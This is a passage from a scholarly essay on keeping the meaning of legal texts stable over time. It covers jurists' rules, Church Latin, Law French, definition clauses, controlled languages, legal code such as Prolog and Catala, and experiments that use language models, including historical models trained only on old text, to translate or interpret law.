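Muslim jurists developed explicit rules for words with more than one sense. They distinguished a word's senses in the general language, in common usage and in religious law. *Salat*, for example, meant "supplication" in the general language but refers in religious law to a prayer with set words and movements. Most jurists held that when a word appears in scripture, its legal sense takes priority, followed by its sense in common usage at the time of the revelation. The theologian al-Baqillani, however, thought that *salat* still meant "supplication" in religious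 law, and that the law had only added conditions for doing it properly. As with "capitation" in the US Constitution, whether the word's sense changed depends on how broadly one defines that sense.

Jurists of the Hanafi school read scripture in the seventh-century language of its revelation, but private promises in the language of the speaker. They ruled that a man who swore not to eat meat and then ate fish had not broken his oath. The Quran calls fish "tender meat", but ordinary speech did not count fish as meat, and an oath is interpreted by the customs of those who swear it. In the fourteenth century al-Shatibi, a jurist in Granada, defended the rule for scripture in terms close to original public meaning. He argued that readers must understand the Quran as the Arabs who first heard it would have done.

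### Latin in the Catholic Church

The Catholic Church kept Latin as its official language long after it had any native speakers. But Church Latin always differed from the Latin of ancient Rome. *Sacramentum*, once a soldier's oath, came to mean a sacrament, and *paganus* went from "villager" to "non-Christian".

Scholars have to supply Latin names for things the Romans never saw. They can describe the thing in older words. The Vatican's *Lexicon Recentis Latinitatis*, a 1990s dictionary of modern Latin, calls a dishwasher an *escariorum lavator*, a "washer of dishes". Scholars can also reuse an old word, as some modern Latinists do when they call a car a *raeda*, a Roman carriage. The first method keeps the old meanings of words but produces long names, while the second gives an old word a new meaning that can mislead anyone who later reads a Roman author. With either method, a Roman who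 knew the words would still not know what a dishwasher or a car was.

Canon 17 of the 1983 Code of Canon Law, the Church's main body of law, requires readers to interpret its laws according to "the proper meaning of the words considered in their text and context". If that meaning remains doubtful, they should look at parallel passages, the purpose and circumstances of the law, and the mind of the legislator. The canon does not define the proper meaning as the classical one, so a canon lawyer has to know how the Church has used a word as well as what it meant in classical Latin.

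Canon 16 lets the legislator, or someone the legislator authorizes, settle a dispute with a binding interpretation. In 1994 the Vatican published one on whether women could serve at the altar. The relevant canon let lay people, *laici*, perform certain functions in worship. Everyone agreed that women could be *laici*, but it was unclear whether serving at the altar was one of those functions. Keeping the language fixed had not settled this question, so the Church relied on an authority, which ruled that altar service was included.

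For most of its history the Church also celebrated Mass in Latin, which few worshippers understood. The Council of Trent kept this practice in the sixteenth century but told priests to explain parts of the service often. After the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s, most parishes changed to their own languages so that worshippers could follow the service, but the Latin text remained the standard for checking translations. In the prayer over the wine, for example, the English version of the 1970s said that Christ's blood was shed "for all", where the Latin has *pro multis*. In 2011 the English was changed to "for many" to match the Latin.

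### Law French and Latin in England

*A Whiff of Multilingualism in Medieval England* describes how English, French and Latin coexisted in England for at least four centuries after the Norman Conquest of 1066. In the royal courts, lawyers came to argue in French while clerks kept the records in Latin. French gradually stopped being anyone's first language in England, but lawyers kept using it.

In 1362 Parliament tried to replace French with English in court pleading through *The Statute of Pleading*. The statute said that people who sued or were sued could not understand what their own lawyers said for them or what the other side said against them, because French was "much unknown" in the realm, in the translation reprinted in Maryland State Archives' *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (1912). The statute, whose official text was in French, ordered lawyers to plead in English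 and clerks to keep the record in Latin.

The statute also protected people from losing a case over the old forms of pleading, as long as the substance of the claim was fully shown. An editor's summary in the Maryland State Archives volume gives this part as "Old Terms and Forms shall be observed in Pleading", which omits this protection. A lawyer who could not read the French and relied on the summary might advise a client that the old forms were compulsory.

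Historians disagree about how much the statute changed in practice, and Bevan (2008), in *English Legal Culture and the Languages of the Law*, reassesses its effect on lawyers. Lawyers certainly continued to write their notes and case reports in French for another three centuries. They had no grammarian like Panini to set a standard and few native speakers to correct them, so their French deteriorated. A report from 1631 describes a prisoner who "ject un Brickbat a le dit Justice que narrowly mist" (threw a brickbat at the said judge, which narrowly missed). Other lawyers of the time could easily understand this sentence, which a Frenchman could not have understood.

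Lawyers also lost track of what some of their own formulas meant. When a prisoner pleaded not guilty, the clerk replied in French that the prisoner was guilty and that the Crown was ready to prove it. This reply appeared in the records as *cul. prist*. According to the usual explanation, later clerks mistook the abbreviation for a single word used to address the prisoner, which is how English got the word *culprit*.

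The republican government that followed the Civil War switched the law to English in 1650, but lawyers returned to the old languages when the monarchy was restored in 1660. Parliament ended the use of those languages in 1731 with a statute titled *An act that all proceedings in courts of justice...* Parliament's reasons were much the same as in 1362. People were in danger of "being ensnared" by proceedings in an unknown language. They could not even read the letters, because clerks used a special handwriting called court hand.

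From March 25, 1733, court documents had to be in English, in ordinary handwriting and without abbreviations, with a £50 fine for violations. Parliament expected mistakes in translation, so it let courts correct them at any time for a reasonable fee. It soon extended the act to Wales, where much of the population did not know English.

### Readers, commentaries and lost access

A language that no one learns at home survives only as long as teachers keep training readers, and each generation can lose some of it. The text of the Rigveda was fixed about a hundred generations of teachers ago, at 32 years each. If each generation had passed on 99% of the surviving word senses correctly, with no way to recover the rest, only about 37% would be left (0.99¹⁰⁰). The recitation patterns kept losses of sound close to zero, because a mistake could be caught and corrected at once, but they did not reveal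 errors of meaning, since a pupil who had learned a wrong meaning would recite just as well.

Commentaries slow the loss of meaning by recording what earlier readers thought, but they also age and need explaining. Yaska's *Nirukta* explains an earlier list of difficult words from the Vedas, and Durga wrote a commentary on the *Nirukta*. A student who depends on Durga is three steps from the hymns, and an error at any step can be mistaken for the original meaning.

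A frozen model would replace this line of teachers with a single reader that needs no successor, so it would not lose 1% of its vocabulary every generation. But ordinary people would still have to learn its language or rely on someone who had, and they could not easily tell whether that person was explaining the text honestly. The complaints of 1362 and 1731 were about this dependence on specialists.

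Defenders of old languages have thought the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. In *Veterum Sapientia* (1962), Pope John XXIII argued that the Church needs a universal, unchanging language that belongs to no one nation. He reasoned that if the Church stated its teachings in modern languages, the meanings would shift, and no version would have the authority to settle disputes about the others. Parliament had accepted part of the argument about universality in 1731, when it let the admiralty court keep using Latin for cases the court certified overseas.

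Edward Coke gave a different reason in 1602, when he defended publishing law reports in French. He feared that unlearned people who read the law in English would "suck out errors" and come to harm by trusting their own understanding. The argument is self-serving from a lawyer, but it has some merit, since a layman may take an English legal term in its everyday sense. Coke was not consistent, since in 1628 he published the first part of his *Institutes* in English and expected readers to profit from it.

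William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* became the standard introduction to English law, still regretted the loss of Latin in 1768. He called it a technical language "calculated for eternal duration". He doubted that the act of 1731 had helped ordinary people, who seemed to him as ignorant of the law as before. Lawyers had found terms such as *habeas corpus* so awkward in English that Parliament almost immediately let them keep the old names. The profession had also stopped training its members to read the old records. Blackstone complained that many clerks and attorneys could hardly read one from the reign of George I, who had died only 41 years earlier.

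## Defined terms, controlled languages and legal code

The founders of a new text can try to prevent later misreadings by fixing the meaning of its words in advance. They can define important terms, write in a restricted form of English, or write the rules as a computer program. To compare these methods, take a rule from an imaginary city:

*A resident parent may claim the school grant for a child. A parent whose income is above 40,000 crowns may not claim it, unless that parent has three or more children.*

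### Definition clauses

Drafters use a definition clause to state what a word means in their text. The city could define a child as a person under sixteen, and a resident as someone who lived in the city for at least 183 days of the previous year. If people later came to use "child" for anyone under 21, readers would still find the intended age in the rule. The definition also narrows the exception, perhaps by accident, because a mother with a ten-year-old and two adult sons would no longer have "three or more children".

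An interpretation act supplies definitions for all of a country's statutes. In English law a "month" ordinarily meant a lunar month of 28 days, until Parliament changed this for new statutes in 1850. Someone who reads "month" in its modern sense in a statute of 1840 would therefore make a six-month deadline about two weeks too long. Britain's current act, from 1978, defines "writing" to include any way of reproducing words in visible form, so it also covers text on a screen. These definitions do not apply if a statute shows a contrary intention, and a judge has to decide from the context whether it does.

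A definition can also give a word a meaning it doesn't have in ordinary English, so a reader who skips the definition may misread the word. Under the British Nationality Act 1981, as Parliament first passed it, a man was the "father" only of his legitimate children, while a woman was the "mother" of all of hers. Parliament later replaced this definition, and since 2009 a child's "father" under the act can be a woman, if she is the mother's partner and the law treats her as the second parent.

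### Attempto Controlled English

A sentence can be ambiguous even when all its words are defined. In "an officer visits a parent with a car", either person could have the car. A controlled language is a restricted form of a natural language, with fixed grammar and vocabulary, designed so that each sentence has one reading. In Attempto Controlled English, which researchers at the University of Zurich began developing in the 1990s, "with a car" always modifies the verb, so the officer makes the visit by car. A writer who means that the parent has the car has to write "a parent who has a car".

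*AceWiki* (2008) describes how Attempto avoids ambiguity by restricting the grammar and applying a small set of interpretation rules. A program then translates each sentence into a form of first-order logic, the logic of "every", "some", "and" and "not". In roughly Attempto's style, the city's rule becomes two sentences:

*Every resident who is a parent of a child and who is not wealthy is eligible.*

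*Every person who has an income that exceeds 40000 crowns and who does not have at least 3 children is wealthy.*

The logic for the first sentence is

∀x [resident(x) ∧ ∃y (child(y) ∧ parent(x, y)) ∧ ¬wealthy(x) → eligible(x)]

In words, for every x, if x is a resident, x is a parent of some child y, and x is not wealthy, then x is eligible. The translation fixes the structure of the rule, but "wealthy" is only a label. The logic would work equally well if it were replaced with a nonsense word, as long as both sentences used the same one.

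Some ordinary sentences don't fit this kind of logic. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) points out that Attempto's translation of "John seeks a unicorn" implies that a unicorn exists. A benefits rule about a person who "seeks a job" has the same structure, but should not require that a particular job exist.

English speakers can read Attempto without training, which is its main advantage over code, but they may not know its interpretation rules. A reader who assumes that the parent has the car will misread the sentence without any warning, much as with a false friend.

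### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

In the 1980s a group at Imperial College London translated much of the British Nationality Act into rules that a computer could run, using Prolog, a programming language based on logic (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*). Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages into about 500 rules in two months of 1983, without expert legal help.

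In the same style, the city's rule would be:

*x may claim if x is resident and x is a parent of y and y is a child and not [x is wealthy]*

*x is wealthy if x's income is above 40,000 and not [x has three or more children]*

To decide whether a woman named Anna may claim, the program starts from the conclusion and works back through the conditions. It establishes each one from another rule, a stored fact, a calculation or an answer the user types in.

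The word "not" behaves differently here than in the Attempto version. In Prolog, "not wealthy" holds whenever the program fails to show that Anna is wealthy, so if nobody has entered her income, the result is that she may claim. The logical formula above gives no answer in that case, because it requires positive information that she is not wealthy. So the drafters have to decide what happens when information is missing, which the English rule did not specify.

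Sergot and colleagues met this problem in the act's provision on abandoned babies, who count as children of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A simple translation would have denied citizenship to a baby whose parents were unknown, the opposite of what the drafters intended. They also found that the act made no provision for withdrawing the baby's citizenship, which would apparently be necessary if someone later identified the parents and neither one qualified.

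### Catala's general rules and exceptions

Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions many pages later, so Sadri kept having to revise earlier rules as she reached later sections. For example, one section allowed an illegitimate child to become legitimate when the parents married, so every rule about parents had to include a date.

Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed the programming language Catala for this pattern. In *Catala* (2021), they base it on default logic, in which a rule has the form

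a : b / c

If a holds and nothing known contradicts b, then c follows. In the city's rule, a is "this person is a resident parent of a child", b is "no exception applies", and c is "this person may claim". Catala also lets programmers rank the exceptions, so they can make having three children override the income limit.

Programmers can write an exception next to the legal passage that creates it, without rewriting the general rule. Suppose the city later bars parents who owe local taxes, but doesn't say whether this applies to large families. A father with three children, a high income and a tax debt now falls under two exceptions with opposite results. According to *CUTECat* (2024), a Catala program raises an error when exceptions conflict or when the law covers no case. A human official might have applied one exception without noticing the conflict.

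### The words at the bottom

In all three forms, drafters explain some words by means of others, and the explanations have to stop somewhere. These are some of the words at the bottom of the city's rule:

| Term | Possible definition | What could still be unclear |
|---|---|---|
| child | A person under sixteen | Very little, if birth records survive |
| resident | Someone who lived in the city for 183 days | Whether a nurse who works there at night and sleeps elsewhere "lived" there |
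| parent | A mother or father, by birth or adoption | Who the mother is when one woman provides the egg and another gives birth |
| income | Money received in a year | Whether loans, gifts or free housing count |

The British Nationality Act contains vague terms, including "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues had their program leave such conditions in its answer, so its answer might be that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

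Semantic change can still affect the program through these words. In one recorded session, the program prompted the user for the name of Peter's father, and the user typed "William". A user today might name a man or woman whom the drafters of 1981 would not have called a father. The code would be the same, but its input would be different. Keeping the old meaning therefore requires a person or model that can answer the program's questions in the language of 1981.

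### Open texture

Even if nobody's use of a word changes, people may have to apply it to a case they never considered. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility "open texture" in 1945. He imagined a substance that passes every known test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. However carefully people had defined gold, they could still be unsure whether to call this substance gold. Open texture differs from vagueness in that a precise word may have no borderline cases until something unexpected happens, while a vague word like "heap" already has them.

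H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. He wrote that a legal concept has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt" (quoted in *Metis AI*, 2026). A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers an ambulance.

The word "mother" seemed precise when Parliament passed the British Nationality Act in 1981. Until the first babies from donated eggs were born around 1984, the woman who gave birth was always the genetic mother too. A model frozen in 1981 could represent exactly what people meant by "mother" and still have no basis for choosing between the egg donor and the woman who gave birth. Parliament later decided that the woman who gives birth is the mother.

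Code can make such a choice harder to see, because a program that has to return yes or no will give an answer for the ambulance too. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a related criticism of a judge who used a language model to test the ordinary meaning of a term, because doing so assumes that there is one correct answer. Programmers can avoid this by using a language such as s(LAW). According to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), it can return several answers, depending on how someone resolves the ambiguity.

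### What code does well

Code works best for numbers, dates, procedures and the order of exceptions. Number words rarely change meaning, and anyone can check a calculation. Drafters can also list most of a procedure's possible outcomes in advance.

Under the US Constitution, for example, a bill becomes law if the president neither signs nor returns it within ten days, not counting Sundays. A program could count those days for centuries. But the bill does not become law if Congress prevents its return "by their Adjournment", and in 1929 the Supreme Court ruled that this included a break between two sessions of the same Congress. A programmer encoding the rule in 1787 would have had to decide in advance whether such a break counted, or leave "adjournment" undefined.

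Code also applies nested exceptions the same way every time. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested language models on rules of the form "A, unless B, unless C". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 cases correctly on an invented spacecraft statute. The researchers ran each of the other seven cases ten more times, and the model failed every time. By April most of those errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. The researchers' own program gave the expected answers throughout, but it was bound to do so because it ran the benchmark's own rules. They work for a company that is developing the program. The test shows that code is consistent, but code would also apply a wrongly coded rule consistently.

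### Tying a word to a measurement

In 1983 an international conference defined the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The second is defined as 9,192,631,770 cycles of a certain radiation from caesium atoms. Someone in the year 2400 who had never seen a ruler could recover the length by experiment. They would still have to understand the definition, but they could check their understanding against nature, which isn't possible for a word like "reasonable".

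Legislatures can similarly replace or supplement some legal terms with numbers. In 1967 Britain added a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood to its law against driving while unfit through drink. Legislatures also set a minimum age instead of requiring maturity, and set speed limits as well as banning dangerous driving. These numbers are easier to apply centuries later than words like "drunk", "mature" or "dangerous".

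But defining a word by a measurement can fix the wrong thing. A DNA test would give "parent" a stable meaning but exclude adoptive parents. If the Seventh Amendment had defined its twenty dollars as 8,320 grains of silver coin, the meaning of "dollars" would be certain, but the threshold would rise and fall with the price of silver. The city could instead set its income limit at twice the median income, which would follow wages and prices, but the limit would then depend on how statisticians define and measure income.

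No measurement keeps most of the meaning of "cruel", "due process" or "good character". A legislature can replace such a term with a number, but doing so changes the rule.

### Worked examples

Drafters can also show how a rule applies. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 attached short illustrations to many of its sections. In one, a person who cuts down a tree on someone else's land, intending to take it dishonestly, commits theft as soon as the tree is severed. The code that replaced it in 2024 also uses illustrations.

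The city could add these cases to its rule:

- Anna has a child of ten and an income of 50,000 crowns. She may not claim.
- Boris has the same income and children of four, eight and twelve. He may claim.
- Clara has the same income, a child of ten and two adult sons. She may not claim.

Clara's case shows that adult sons don't count toward the three children. A reader who had lost the definition of "child", or who gave the word a later meaning, could use her case to discover the mistake.

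Drafters' examples can test a new interpreter. If a misreading changes the outcome in 5% of cases, sixty typical examples have about a 95% chance of including at least one that exposes it (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The test works only for cases like those the drafters imagined, and no example written in 1791 would have covered a wiretap. The words in the examples can also change meaning, but a whole story is harder to misread than a single term.

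Researchers can use past cases to clarify vague legal terms. *XAI-LAW* (2026) encodes articles of the Italian Criminal Code by hand and uses a program to learn further rules from judgments. The learned rules carry a special marker, because earlier judgments in Italy are only suggestions and do not become part of the code.

### Language models as translators of law

Translating a statute by hand takes a long time, so researchers have tried using language models. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025), models translated French provisions on taxes, benefits and inheritance into Catala. The best models produced grammatically valid code for 93.3% of the test provisions, but valid code can still get the law wrong. In some samples a model invented dates, and in another it left out an exception. Lorenzo and colleagues do not claim that the code is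 usable as it is.

Similar errors appear in one set of tests in *Know Your Limits* (2026), where all of Claude's code for a logic solver was usable, but 25.5% of its answers were wrong. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example involving satellites, with code written by a model from January 2024. The code ran, but it used a function that measures distance along the Earth's surface, so it calculated the distance between two points 400 kilometres apart in height as zero.

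The best results come from tax forms. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models write a small function for each box on US forms. Their system compared every box with worked tax returns, and a model rewrote any function that gave a wrong result. They then tested the programs on separate returns written by accountants. For tax year 2025, GPT-6 got 66% of returns right when it calculated them directly with web search. The program it wrote got 95% right before corrections and 100% after. Weaker models did worse, and one got no returns right.

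A perfect score on these returns does not prove the program is right for every taxpayer, because the test set exercised only about 73% of the program's branches. In a separate check, Han and colleagues compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference version. They proved 43 equivalent and found six errors in the model's code and one in the reference version. They chose tax forms because the instructions are already close to a program. They place a constitution at the other extreme, with the most authority and the least detail.

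Tests are less informative if the person who writes the answers has misread the law. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, had models encode the Korean rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized. Given the right provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote rules that matched Bae's own version in 98.9% of cases, but matched what the companies had reported about themselves in only 89.0%. Some of that gap reflects missing data or mistakes by the companies. Part of it involves a clause with two plausible readings, where the companies' reports supported Bae's reading in 130 of 189 cases.

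Different models also encode the same law differently. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) had nine models encode ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to search for cases in which two versions gave different answers. About half of the 304 comparable pairs differed on at least one case. In one such case, a system sold to police infers people's race from their faces. Four models' versions of the EU's AI Act banned the system and four allowed it, because they encoded an exception for law enforcement differently. Legal commentators also disagree about that exception.

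Human coders can differ even more, since anyone who encodes a law has to interpret it. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) cites an experiment in which three experienced coders worked separately on the same part of the Australian Copyright Act. Even when the researchers compared meaning rather than exact wording, the coders agreed on only about 50% of the terms and 3% of the rules.

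### A text that citizens cannot read

Law written only as code would make most people depend on specialists, as Law French once did, though they already do in some areas, such as US tax. In an abstract reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Lawsky*, the law professor Sarah Lawsky describes the present way of applying US tax law as a "patchwork of forms, worksheets, and secret programs". Public Catala code, with the statute beside it, would be easier to check than this patchwork.

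The meaning of code can also change. In version 2 of the programming language Python, 3/2 gave 1 because the slash rounded down when dividing whole numbers. In Python 3, released in 2008, it gives 1.5. Anyone preserving a legal program would therefore also have to preserve an exact description of its programming language.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes keeping a provision in ordinary language and pairing it with code that has only the authority the legislation gives it. The legislature would then have to decide which version prevails if they conflict. If the English prevails, courts can correct coding errors, but the English words can still change meaning. If the code prevails, its errors become law, and people who relied on the English may lose their case.

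For a constitution, it makes sense to give code authority over little more than counting votes, calculating dates and ordering the steps of a procedure. Errors in these rules are relatively easy to find, and the rules can be written just as precisely in English. "Due process" and "cruel and unusual punishments" would remain in ordinary language, and an interpreter would still have to know what those words meant at the founding.

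## Training a model only on the language of one period

When a present-day model is told to read a clause as someone in 1787 would have, its training on later text still affects its reading. Mirac Suzgun called this the "temporal mismatch problem" in a talk on originalism for a Stanford Law School conference.

### Asking a modern model to imitate the past

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested whether instructions and examples are enough to make a modern model write in the style of an earlier period. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, paragraphs from books of 1905 to 1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. They then used a second program, trained to estimate when a text was written, to date the continuations, and its estimates peaked in the twenty-first century. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between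 the estimated dates of the continuations and those of real passages was 0.31, on the same 0 to 1 scale that Card used for word substitutes. It rose slightly, to 0.35, when GPT-4o was shown twenty examples instead of one. For GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, the divergence was 0.006.

The researchers then trained a smaller version of GPT-4o further on about 2,000 passages from the period, which lowered its score to 0.002. This fooled the program, but experts could still often tell the difference. They were shown four answers to the same question, three from models and one from a real book, and asked to pick the real one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time and the retrained model's answer 30% of the time. A perfect imitation would have been chosen as often as the real passage.

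These experiments tested writing, but an interpreter mainly reads. Many people who understand Jane Austen couldn't write a convincing page in her style. There is less evidence on reading. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) had models infer the climate from texts that were centuries old. When the models had no examples to guide them, their errors shifted toward warmer estimates as the texts became more recent, in all six model families. The paper's explanation is that what a model learned in training conflicts with the content of the passage. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that models did worse on older court decisions than on those since 1954, though this may be because their training included less text about the older ones.

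Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a small OpenAI model reconstruct 30 entries from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*. Only 32% of the nouns the model listed were in the real entries (precision, P), and it recovered only 10% of the nouns that were there (recall, R). The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), was 0.15 for nouns and as low as 0.07 for other kinds of words. Under "Greatness", for example, the 1911 edition refers readers to "Infinity" and "Wonder", among others, while the model suggested "Power" and "Excellence".

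This is weak evidence that the model was reading the past through modern English. The instructions asked for short lists, which limited recall, and the scoring counted synonyms as errors. Boudourides also didn't test the model on a modern thesaurus, where it might have done just as badly.

### Collecting and dating the texts

The alternative is a historical model, trained only on text from one period. Two of the largest in English are TypewriterLM, with a cutoff of 1913, and talkie-1930, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes collecting books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Talkie's builders stopped at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

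Builders usually take dates from library catalogs, which can be misleading. For a journal, the catalog may give only the year of the first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a text from before 1913. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's mistakes to this problem. The model had described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

*Wieszcz-XIX*, which describes models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, shows how much work it takes to check for later material. Its author searched the texts for words such as "Gestapo" and for later years. But later years also appeared in texts that belonged there, such as a 1908 loan agreement that mentioned 1968 and an old encyclopedia in which scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989. The date field flagged none of the thirteen scans of modern editions, which were found only by checking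 which library collections they came from. Even so, up to 0.38% of the text may still be later than 1918, partly because one library classified translations by the period of the original work.

Editions of old works also contain later prefaces and notes. wal.sh's *presci-6L256d* describes a model whose training text is meant to stop at 1543. About a quarter of the raw texts sampled contained later vocabulary, almost all of it from nineteenth-century translators' prefaces and editors' notes. A model of the language of 1787 would have the same problem, since Card found notes by modern editors in the founding-era corpus.

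Talkie's builders used a program that looks for telltale short sequences of words and rejects documents that seem too recent, but it missed some. An earlier version with 7 billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion version still retains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking several historical models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. To count as recalling an event, a model had to give the right year and some correct detail. No model recalled more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. But TypewriterLM recalled at most 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, so its failure to recall later ones is weak evidence that nothing leaked. Talkie's result is stronger evidence, because it recalled 34.5% of earlier events. The test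 can't detect later attitudes or theories, though, and these may matter more. In a model of the language of 1787, training on a nineteenth-century treatise on the Commerce Clause would do more harm than training on a report of who won the Battle of Waterloo.

### Scanning, tokenizing and pretraining

Before training, software has to turn pictures of pages into text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI systems transcribe more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which the training text is supposed to exclude. Founding-era print is probably even harder to transcribe, since the long *s* causes many errors in the existing corpus from that period.

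The builders then need a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The usual method starts with single characters and finds the adjacent pair that appears most often, such as *t* and *h*. It joins them into a new token, *th*, and repeats until it has enough tokens. Luo and colleagues ran this on their own historical texts and stopped at 32,000 tokens. A tokenizer made from today's web might have a single token for "software" and break "whereof" into pieces, which would build some modern vocabulary into the model before training began.

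In pretraining, the main round of training, TypewriterLM went through its 54 billion tokens about 2.6 times. To see what talkie lost by training only on old text, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, with the same design and amount of computing. The two did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on knowledge. Dropping the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

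Training on old text seems to help a model follow old prose. Luo and colleagues took a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and had Claude rewrite the scenes in an older style. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The score of TypewriterLM, which was trained on old text, rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. However, Qwen3-4B still scored higher, and the older style was a modern imitation.

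### Teaching it to answer

The second round of training needs example questions and answers that don't bring in modern English. One solution, in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), is to keep only modern examples with no facts that could go out of date. That may be enough for a model with a recent cutoff, but the remaining examples, such as "timeless" math problems, are still in today's English.

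Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM. They build each answer from a passage written before 1913, and a program rejects the answer unless every word belongs to

V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the source passage p, and A is a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou". Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. The program allows for small differences in word form and for scanning errors. Suppose the passage is "Every person who keeps a carriage shall pay a yearly duty." The answer "A person who keeps a carriage shall pay the duty" would pass, but "Vehicle owners pay an annual tax" would fail.

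The questions follow a looser rule. Claude wrote them for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for knowledge from after the period. Luo and colleagues then trained a copy of the historical model to write questions, which produced 287,860 more examples.

The rule controls which words appear but not what they mean. An answer based on Article IV of the Constitution could use "domestic violence" for assaults within a family and still pass, because both words are in the passage. The people who build the answers would have to catch such mistakes.

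Talkie's first question-and-answer examples came from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, whose regular layout makes them easy to extract. Its builders then had Claude judge its answers and trained it to produce more like those Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but the training also introduced modern habits. The 7-billion-parameter version began answering in listicles, the numbered lists common on popular websites. Levine and colleagues hope to use historical models as judges in future.

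Even period examples can pull a model toward the wrong date. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, suggests in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) that manuals such as one from 1859 gave it the manner of a Victorian parlor, although its training text also included the 1920s. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* similarly suggests that tuning models with different cutoffs on one set of pre-1999 examples may have weakened each model's grasp of its own period.

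### How well models represent the past

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) compares historical and modern models on 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Some ask the model to fill in a missing phrase or sentence, and others ask for a fact or a short passage of writing. Each question specifies a context. One asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the model must answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had led the way themselves. One of the wrong answers is a real passage from an 1882 British colonial report that credits Macaulay.

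Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. In likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. The researchers calculate how probable it finds each possible answer, using the average over the answer's n tokens:

(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

If the real answer gets the highest score, the model has chosen correctly. In free generation, the model writes its own answer, and Claude compares it with real answers and wrong ones. The two sets of scores measure different things, so the first two rows of this table are not comparable with the last three:

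| Model | Scoring | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Facts and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before chat training | Likelihood | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's modern twin | Likelihood | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Talkie, after chat training | Free generation | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Free generation | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Free generation | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

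Talkie and its twin share a design, so talkie's lead is good evidence that training on old text makes a model better at predicting what people of the period were likely to write. But talkie is poor at applying this in its own answers, and seems to have trouble following even the instruction to fill a gap.

GPT-6 Astra's scores also show that the earlier findings about imitation quickly went out of date. On average, GPT-4o's answers sounded about 79 years too modern, while GPT-6 Astra's were off by only four years. But its writing is still recognizable as pastiche. Recent models exaggerate the differences from today, adding "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them or making female characters too pious. On the scale for written passages, real ones averaged 90 and no model scored above 72.

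Recent models are better at recognizing period writing than at producing it. When Underwood and colleagues asked several models to choose between the real answer and one of their own poor ones, they chose correctly 71% to 84% of the time. The researchers suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may be modern models that review their own mistakes, rather than models trained on nothing later than the period. This is encouraging for using a modern model to read an old clause, because choosing between two proposed readings also requires recognition.

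Some differences are hard to notice. A medical textbook of 1888 calls the heartbeat "the real cause" of blood flow, where a modern model wrote "the primary driver". Every word of the modern version existed in 1888, but "real cause" implies that there is only one. *Chronologic* also avoids famous texts, which modern models might have memorized. A constitution, by contrast, is famous, and a modern model has read many later opinions about what its clauses mean.

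A historical model could help with such clauses even if it wrote badly. Lawyers could give it the text around a disputed phrase and compare the probabilities it assigned to "insurrection" and "assault" as the next word. Underwood and colleagues propose similar experiments for studying manners, but they think no model they tested is reliable enough yet.

### How much text there is from 1787

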